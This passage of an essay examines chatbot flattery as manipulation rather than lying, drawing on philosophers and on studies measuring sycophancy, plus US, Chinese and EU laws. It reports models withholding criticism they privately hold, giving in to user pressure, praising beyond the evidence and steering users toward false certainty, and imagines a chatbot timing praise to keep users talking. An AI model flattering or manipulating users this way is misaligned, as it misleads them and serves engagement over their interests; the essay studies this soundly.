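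Plutarch, in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (an essay on telling flatterers from friends, in Frank Cole Babbitt's translation of 1927), objects that flatterers imitate friendship. Their pleasantness doesn't give them away, because true friends are pleasant too and praise each other when it is deserved. A skilled flatterer even imitates frankness, but with a kind that "winks while it frowns". Plutarch advises people to test a friend as they would a coin, before they need him, and he suggests several tests:

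- **Change your mind.** If you criticize an acquaintance, a flatterer says that he disliked the man long ago. If you praise the same man the next day, the flatterer is delighted to agree.
- **Say something absurd.** Offer senseless advice or corrections, and see whether he objects to any of them.
- **Notice what he will not share.** A friend joins in the best things, whereas a flatterer also goes along with your faults.

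Plutarch says that he has no use for a friend who changes and nods whenever he does, because "my shadow better performs that function". Plutarch's tests for flattery are easy to try on a chatbot. The writer could propose moving the letter in her story to the first page, wait for the chatbot to approve, then propose moving it back and see whether it approves again. Some ChatGPT users already run Plutarch's second test by submitting bad business ideas on purpose.

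The writer already knows the result when she gets reply D. Like someone who knowingly buys a replica of a painting, she has a counterfeit but has not been cheated. Plutarch can then object only that the imitation may take the place of real friendship.

If nothing measurable goes wrong, whether that would be a loss depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain matter, the writer loses nothing as long as the chatbot is as pleasant as her friend. But many philosophers think friendship is good for people whether or not they notice its absence. If they are right, a writer who lets the chatbot replace her blunt friend is worse off, even if she is content. This argument doesn't apply to a writer who enjoys the chatbot and keeps the friend.

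### Praise that sets the standard

Praise can also harm people by teaching them what to value in themselves. *Mary Astell on Flattery and Self-Esteem* (Blank, 2015) reconstructs this argument from essays the English writer published between 1694 and 1700. She argued that men praised women for the qualities that attracted men, so women came to overrate these "smaller Matters" and underrate their virtue and their minds. They could be vain about some qualities and still think too little of themselves because they undervalued others.

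Even if a woman is as charming as her admirer says, his compliments still encourage her to judge herself by her charm. Blank calls this "definitional flattery" and thinks it also occurs elsewhere, such as when a boss compliments an employee on a way of working that the boss knows will exhaust him. Such cases count against Eylon and Heyd's claim that people normally flatter their superiors, because a person who sets the standards for someone else's self-esteem gains power over them.

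Reply D praises the writer for writing. She knows that this is no evidence about her story, but she may still notice what gets praised. After a hundred such replies, she might care more about being a writer than about writing well, even if she still judges every story accurately and knows exactly how the chatbot works.

Whether this would involve a false belief is debatable. Blank says Astell's flatterers deceive women about their real interests, so he might say the writer has come to believe falsely that being a writer is what matters. But people can change what they care about without forming any opinion on what they ought to care about, much as they pick up an accent.

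If flattery does change people's standards, asking them what they think on reflection, as Tarsney proposes, may not reveal the problem. Once the writer cares mainly about being a writer, she may think carefully about her choice and be satisfied with it. We could ask her before she starts using the chatbot, but people also change their standards for good reasons, and teachers try to help them do so. The Romans even had a phrase for teaching by praising, *laudando praecipere*, according to an essay in Time.

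One difference may be that a good teacher shares the standards by which she praises. Daniel Telech's *Standing to praise* (2024) argues, according to its abstract on PhilArchive, that even deserved praise can be inappropriate if the person praising is not committed to the value in question. Someone who is always late, for example, is in a poor position to praise a colleague's punctuality. A chatbot that admires both good and broken plots shows no commitment to good plotting, so its praise would be inappropriate even for a good story. This fault does not require deceiving anyone, but it seems closer to bad manners than to a serious wrong.

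The harm Astell describes is the most worrying one that reply D could miss, but also the most speculative. Experiments have tested whether flattering chatbots lead people to rate themselves more highly, which is a different question from whether the flattery changes what people value themselves for.

### Flattery as a social lubricant

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that it is misguided to look for a wrong common to all manipulation. He argues that no feature that would make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, and concludes that manipulation is not *pro tanto* wrong.

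He then considers whether manipulation might still be bad in itself, and argues that this is implausible because human life depends on it so much. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, get over their inhibitions and understand each other when reasoning would fail or make things worse. For example, a host may admire a nervous guest's tie to put him at ease, when explaining why he shouldn't be nervous would probably make him more nervous. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan similarly observes that we often accept some manipulation among family and friends, such as when we cheer up a friend. The essay in Time calls flattery a transaction in which "both parties come out ahead".

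The Encyclopedia replies that if we define manipulation broadly enough to include such harmless cases, we still have to explain what makes the other cases wrong. In the second argument, Cohen also infers "not bad" from "indispensable" rather quickly. Surgery is indispensable, but there is still something bad about cutting a person open, which is why surgeons avoid it when a pill will do. Cohen could answer that the host's compliment is different because nobody would prefer a dinner party without such compliments. This is true of many compliments, and it is a good reason to doubt that all flattery is even slightly wrong.

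The defence is weaker for chatbots, because the writer doesn't need to get along with a program the way a host and a guest need to get along with each other. But she might need encouragement before she dares to show her work to people. If reply D gives her that, it does some of the good that Cohen describes, though the reply hasn't eased her relations with anyone if she shows her stories only to the chatbot.

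### Gibert's challenge

Sophie Gibert accepts that some manipulation is wrong but denies that it is wrong because it is manipulation. In her summary of the argument, in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she says most philosophers think wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, bypasses or non-rationally influences a person's practical reasoning. She rejects this view and argues that manipulation is wrong when it infringes some other right a person has against interference.

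In one of Gibert's cases, which is close to flattery, a negotiator plays on the ego of the man across the table. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, imagines the negotiator doing this with reverential praise. The man reasons worse as a result, but Gibert does not think the negotiator has wronged him at all. It would be different if the negotiator brought up sensitive information about his past to make him too ashamed to bargain well.

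On Gibert's view, reply D is wrong only if it infringes a right. If she only wanted a chat and knew what she would get, it seems to infringe none, just as it seems to involve no injustice of the kind Klenk's account requires, so there would be nothing wrong with it.

Parmer objects that it is controversial whether negotiators may behave like this. Some writers on negotiation think the two sides should look for an agreement that suits both without bluffing or misleading each other. Even if the negotiator does nothing wrong, Parmer argues, this may be because negotiation has special conventions. Boxers may knock each other out, but this does not show that knocking people out is normally acceptable. Parmer also points out that people constantly complain of manipulation as such. If Gibert is right, they are always really complaining about something else, and she needs to explain why so many people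 misunderstand their own complaint.

Anyone who appeals to rights here also risks inventing them to fit the cases. In an example Parmer discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue. Gibert suggests that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that, without a general theory of these rights, it is arbitrary to include a right against being misled and leave out a right against being manipulated.

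Even if the conventions of negotiation make flattery fair there, it doesn't follow that flattery by a chatbot is fair. A negotiator knows that he is in a contest and can use tricks of his own, whereas a writer who opens a chatbot has not entered a contest. This objection only shows that Gibert's example doesn't settle the case, though. Her question about which right the chatbot infringed is still a good one, and it may have no answer for the writer who wanted a pleasant evening.

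### Making someone feel better against her will

Flattery is easier to object to when the writer does not want the warmth. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* argues that making people feel better can be manipulative, even if it works and has no selfish motive. Its main example is the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges happiness for people she hardly knows, for instance by engineering a love affair. Someone who is getting over a relationship or has a big project to finish may not want to fall in love just then, however blissful it would be.

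The essay explains this with its veto power view. Pleasure, love and knowledge are good for a person only if she is willing to have them, and she may also object to how they come about. Someone looking for love may still not want her friends to arrange it over dinner. If she is unwilling, a busybody who arranges it anyway does her no good, so there is no benefit to weigh against the interference.

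The essay also argues that manipulation wrongs the person who is manipulated. Suppose Frank steals some lovely earrings and gives them to Jane. He has wronged the earrings' owner but not Jane, whereas Amélie has wronged the people she manipulates.

Suppose the writer tells the chatbot to list the problems in her story and leave out the compliments, but it begins with warm praise anyway. She knows the praise is not evidence that the story is good, yet it still cheers her up. She has no false belief, has come to no harm and has even enjoyed the praise, but she can fairly complain that she asked the chatbot to leave it out. The complaint is trivial if the chatbot merely made a mistake, but it would be more serious if the company had found that unwanted warmth keeps people subscribed and left it in for that reason.

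This complaint does not require the veto power view, which is hard to accept in full. A person in a bad mood may refuse to be cheered up and later be glad that a friend cheered her up anyway. The essay allows exceptions for severe depression, and for surprises the person would presumably welcome, such as a birthday party. The essay also expresses doubt that someone can have a complaint if her interests are unaffected, but this seems too strict. If a neighbour lets himself into a house without permission and does the washing-up, the owner is better off, but she may still object to his coming in. Gibert could agree, since she recognizes rights against interference.

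### Users who ask for praise

If refusing praise makes a difference, asking for it should too. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* compares requested flattery to horror films, which use every trick available to frighten people who have paid to be frightened. A user who has had a terrible day and asks a chatbot to say something nice about her poem is in much the same position as the audience. If she knows she will get praise whatever the poem is like, it is hard to see how the praise wrongs her.

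Her consent only covers what she agreed to, though. Parmer notes that letting someone into your house does not give him permission to destroy your property. Likewise, a user who asks for praise of her poem has not asked for praise of her business plan. A film also ends after two hours, but a user may choose a flattering model once and then consult it about everything. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* describes innocent emotional influence as a kind of exchange, in which one person stays alert to whether the other is still willing. A setting the user chose months ago is poor evidence that she is still willing.

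It can also be unclear what counts as asking. The same essay distinguishes being willing to have something from merely having an appetite for it. A person's mouth may water at a bowl of walnuts that she has decided to save for her guests. Similarly, a writer may give a thumbs-up to every compliment and still prefer, on reflection, a chatbot that gave fewer. The preference for an affirming chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues found could reflect either willingness or appetite, and we can find out which by asking people what they want from a chatbot when it is not praising them.

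Consent does not answer every objection to flattery. A person can agree to something that is bad for her, so a writer who chooses the chatbot over her friends may still lose what Plutarch thought valuable, though she could no longer blame the company. Astell's argument raises a harder problem. If months of praise have changed what the writer values, her wish for more praise is partly caused by the flattery, so what she wanted at the start is better evidence of her consent.

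Some people will think that asking for empty praise is itself a weakness. Eylon and Heyd are more sympathetic. They trace people's susceptibility to flattery to a reasonable concern for others' opinions, and in a passage Blank quotes, they call the vice "one of weakness, not of wickedness". Astell likewise thought that people accept flattery because it resembles love and honour, which are excellent things.

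Neither explanation quite fits someone who knows that the praise is empty, because she does not mistake it for esteem. She may be more like a nervous speaker who plays a recording of applause before going on stage. The speaker knows that nobody is clapping for her, but the recording still helps. Relying on the recording would become a weakness if she stopped caring what her real audience thought.

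These judgments can also be condescending. The Encyclopedia cites Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists who, she thought, were too quick to see manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices the economists considered irrational. Someone who picks a flattering chatbot may get plenty of criticism at work and want something else in the evening, so her choice alone is no evidence that the chatbot has manipulated her. It would be more telling if she had said beforehand that she wanted honest criticism and then kept choosing the chatbot that never gave her any.

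## What changes when flattery is treated as manipulation and not as lying

If flattery is a form of lying, a company that wants its chatbot to flatter people less should find and correct the chatbot's false statements. If flattery is manipulation, the company also needs to know what the praise depends on and how it affects people, even when every word is true. Legislators who want to restrict flattery also have to choose between these approaches.

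### What a test for lies misses

A test for lies compares a chatbot's statements with the facts, or with the answer the same model gives when nobody has hinted at what they want to hear. It works well on the chatbot that changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney. In the example of the story about the two sisters, it would catch reply A, which calls a broken plot brilliant, if someone had first established that the plot is broken. It would miss the other three replies because they contain little or nothing false.

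*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such a test can miss. It used 400 maths and medical questions from SycEval, an older benchmark in which a challenger disputes the model's answer. SycEval records only whether the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An AI judge that read the same exchanges in full found fault with 57 of them, and SycEval's method had flagged only 20 of those, even with the better of two graders. The other 37 were mild faults in which the model reached the right conclusion but accommodated the user in some other way, for instance by flattering him, hedging or adopting a false premise.

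The older method also raised false alarms. It flagged 20 exchanges that the judge cleared, and in nine of them the model had corrected its own mistake after a fair challenge.

### Praise and agreement inside a model

Stopping a chatbot from agreeing with false claims may not stop it from flattering users. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two behaviours have a common source inside language models. They used users' claims about simple arithmetic and facts, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and varied whether the user was right and whether the answer contained praise like "You are fantastic".

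As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over answers with praise and subtracted the average over answers without it, which gave a direction in the model's internal space that represents praise. They found directions for false agreement and correct agreement in the same way, then compared the directions on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

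In the early layers, false and correct agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the model was treating them differently even though both repeat the user's answer. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. When the researchers added the praise direction to the model's internal numbers while it was writing, it praised users more but agreed with them about as often as before. Adding the direction for false agreement left praise almost unchanged.

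A developer could therefore train away false agreement and leave the flattery intact. The praise direction might also be used to detect flattery even when nothing in it is false. But Vennemeyer and colleagues did not separate deserved from undeserved praise in this work, so such a detector could flag a tutor's fair compliment as well as reply A. They also inserted the praise themselves, so the experiment shows that the model represents praise, but not that it represents an attempt to please.

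### Comparing a model's judgment with what it tells the user

Another method uses the model's own judgment as the standard, which helps when nobody can be sure whether a plot works. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed seven models Reddit posts, including 200 about personal conflicts. They first asked each model to evaluate the narrator as a third party, wording the request five ways and taking the majority verdict. They then sent the model the same post as if the user had written it.

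In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. A model that evaluated the juror as a stranger called his actions highly unethical. When the juror was the user and had been feeling sad, the model told him that a sense of satisfaction was understandable.

Across the conflicts, models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgments they had made about the narrator. Where the models had first sided with the user, Llama became harsher in only 4.0% of cases and Claude in none. Telling the models that the user was lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. When posts stated unpopular opinions, models told that the user was unhappy often stopped taking any position, which Li and colleagues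 call evasive sycophancy.

This method can catch reply B, because it detects criticism that the model could have made and didn't, and it can catch reply C as an evasion. But the comparison changes the request as well as the person. The researchers explicitly asked for an evaluation of the stranger but added no request to the user's post, so some of the missing criticism may be ordinary tact towards someone who wanted to talk. The effect of mood is better evidence, since the request was the same with and without it. The method also ignores tone, and it would miss a model that overrates everyone's work, because its private and public verdicts would match.

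A user's stated opinion adds a further complication, because an opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a comparison in which someone else holds the opinion. Suppose a model gives a plot a 50% chance of working, 60% when told that another reader thinks it works, and 75% when the user says she thinks it works. Only the 15-point difference between the last two figures counts as sycophancy. The method measures agreement, not praise, so it would apply to the writer only if she had said what she thought of her plot.

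### Telling flattery from kindness

If a test penalizes all kindness, developers who use it will make their chatbots cold. Pulipaka and colleagues designed a test called FIGS to avoid this. One AI model plays a user who spends five messages pressing for the answer he wants, and another gives the conversation two scores. The sycophancy score covers faults such as giving in to pressure and praising people beyond what the evidence supports. The validation score covers whether the chatbot acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and left his decisions to him. If a user believes the earth is flat and his friends have just humiliated him for it, the chatbot should tell him that the earth is round and that the humiliation sounds painful.

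In 390 conversations written to provoke sycophancy, eight recent models had failure rates ranging from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). On average, 16% of the conversations contained praise, criticism or blame out of proportion to the evidence.

The judge decides how serious a failure is by imagining the response without the sentence that most favours the user. If the recommendation would stay the same, the failure is usually mild. This test makes sense if flattery is dangerous because it misinforms people. On the manipulation view, however, a compliment that leaves the advice unchanged could still be serious, because it could be what brings the user back the next day.

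The table applies the tests to the four replies, assuming that the plot really is broken.

| Test | A: false praise | B: selective true praise | C: empty warmth | D: empty warmth, seen through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking statements against facts | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Praise direction inside the model (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Probably caught | Depends on how gushing the praise is | Caught if the warmth registers as praise | Same as C |
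| Private judgment against reply (Li and colleagues) | Caught if the model privately faults the plot | Caught on the same condition | Caught as an evasion on the same condition | Same as C |
| FIGS (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Caught | Caught if she asked for a verdict | Probably caught only if she asked for a verdict | Same as C |

The last two columns match because replies C and D contain the same words. Testing only the chatbot's output cannot show whether the writer has seen through the warmth or been drawn by it away from a critic she would prefer, so finding out requires an experiment on the writer herself.

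### A chatbot that says only true things

Developers who regard flattery as lying might try to make every statement true. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to test whether this would protect a perfectly rational user. Applied to the writer, each round of conversation in their model has four steps:

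1. The writer says either that her plot works or that it doesn't. She starts out 50% sure, and the surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot notes two points about the plot. Each point has a 60% chance of being favourable if the plot works and a 40% chance if it is broken.
3. The chatbot reports one point. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a truthful sycophant picks a point that supports what she has just said, if it has one.
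4. She updates her estimate by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Suppose the plot is broken but the writer says it works. An impartial chatbot would give her a favourable point 40% of the time. The truthful sycophant does so whenever at least one of its two points is favourable, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each favourable point multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the first one raises her confidence that the plot works from 50% to 60%. After 12 more favourable points than critical ones, she is over 99% sure. As her confidence grows, she says more often that the plot works, and so hears more in its favour.

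Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot always invented support for the user's view, and less often when the chatbot could report only true points. But even when a chatbot limited to true points chose them to please the user in only 10% of its replies, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

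Truthfulness therefore helps, but it does not fix reply B, which the sycophant in the model keeps giving round after round. The result does not show that flattery can manipulate someone without a false belief, because selective truth can still deceive. The only harm in the model is a false belief, and the simulated user takes no pleasure in approval.

### Users who have been warned

A warning changes how much the writer can infer from the same evidence. If she knew that the chatbot always looked for a point that would please her, she would expect to hear a favourable one 84% of the time if her plot worked (1 − 0.4²) and 64% of the time if it was broken. Hearing one would raise her estimate of the chance that the plot works from 50% to only 57%. If the chatbot gave her a critical point after she had praised the plot, her estimate would fall to 31%.

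Warned users in the simulations had a harder task, because they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic but had to work out how often from its replies. Warnings still greatly reduced false certainty. When the chatbot could also invent evidence, moderate sycophancy was the most dangerous, because warned users soon noticed a chatbot that did little except please them. Combining warnings with truthfulness did not remove the problem. A truthful sycophantic chatbot misled warned users more than one that could invent evidence, perhaps because selecting evidence is harder to detect than inventing it.

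The paper's title makes the danger to warned users sound greater than it is. These users correctly understand how the chatbot works, so a standard result in probability theory (Ville's inequality) limits how often they can become very confident in something false. A user who starts at 50% will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Even that rate would be a serious problem for a product with a billion users.

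Real people may also respond to warnings less rationally. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that his chatbot was sycophantic, but his delusion continued. His case is weak evidence of how well warnings work for most users, because he became suspicious when he was already delusional and might have responded differently to a clear warning at the start.

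A user who fully understood and remembered a warning would be in the same position as the writer who gets reply D. The experiments with flattering computers did not settle whether praise still changes what such users do. A company that takes the manipulation view seriously would therefore have to check how its warned users behave instead of assuming that the warning was enough.

### Changing what earns praise

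The remaining option is to make praise depend on the user's work rather than her wish to hear it. The simplest way to try this is with a system prompt. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed their eight models to put accuracy first, sycophancy and undeserved praise both fell sharply in all of them. Treating flattery as inaccuracy thus removed some flattery that a fact-checker would miss. It also made most of the models colder, as these figures for two of them show.

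| Model and instruction | Conversations failed for sycophancy | Conversations failed for poor validation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary prompt | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |

The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for firm judgments, proportionate warmth and attention to what the user had shared. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models they tested, to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra. No model failed on validation in more than 2 of 110 conversations. The researchers had tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the results show that a chatbot can be warm without flattering people. Such a reply to the writer might say that clearing out a mother's house is a hard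 thing to write about, that the dialogue is good, and that the letter has to arrive sooner.

Changing how chatbots are trained would address the cause of their flattery more directly. Li and colleagues suggest training models to separate a sympathetic tone from the verdict. Atwell and colleagues rewarded models for changing their estimates only as far as their own earlier estimates justified, and found that sycophancy fell. Their method deals with agreement, though. Pulipaka and colleagues note that no fix at the training stage is established yet. Even carefully filtered training data can produce a sycophantic model.

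Proportionate praise fixes replies A and B, and it gives the writer a reason to be pleased, which reply C does not. It might still not satisfy someone who holds the manipulation view. A company could train its chatbot to give only deserved compliments, but to give them whenever a user seems about to leave. Each compliment would be accurate and proportionate, but its timing would still serve to keep the user talking. Testers would have to check when the chatbot gives praise as well as whether the user has earned it.

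### Laws on flattery by chatbots

Some legislators have started to treat praise itself as a manipulative technique. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with their users. Many of the rules concern false beliefs. California's law, for example, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Such a notice doesn't help the writer who gets reply D, because she already knows she is talking to a machine.

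Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) goes further. From 1 January 2027, it requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship with a child. These include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The praise does not have to be false, and nobody has to show that it harmed the child. The rule applies only if the chatbot is aimed at minors or the operator knows that the user is under 18.

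If the writer were 15, even reply D could fall under this rule, which applies whether or not she believes the praise, but the rule would not protect her from any of the four replies if she were 40. The word "designed" may also cause difficulty, because a company whose chatbot learned from users' ratings to gush could argue that it never designed the praise to do anything. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, a Californian bill avoids this problem by defining "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of increasing engagement, so an unplanned effect would be enough. To count as "excessively sycophantic", the behaviour must also be likely to substantially subvert or impair the user's autonomy.

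Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's chatbot law on 28 October 2026. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that "flattery or sycophancy" is one of 12 behaviours that the law bars chatbots from showing to minors from January 2027. The version that the law firm Fox Rothschild summarized before the signing listed deception about whether the chatbot is human or sentient separately, so legislators did not treat flattery as merely a case of that deception. Popular AI points out that the law does not specify where encouragement ends and flattery begins. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold to children, just as the accuracy prompt made most of the models in FIGS cold.

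China's rules on human-like chatbots cover adults as well as minors. The measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and forbid providers from catering excessively to users or inducing emotional dependency, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

The European Union's AI Act also protects adults, but its conditions are stricter and it does not mention praise. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, naming manipulation and deception separately. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Praise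 that led a user into a dangerous delusion might meet the harm condition, but praise that led the writer to show her next story to a chatbot instead of a blunt friend almost certainly would not.
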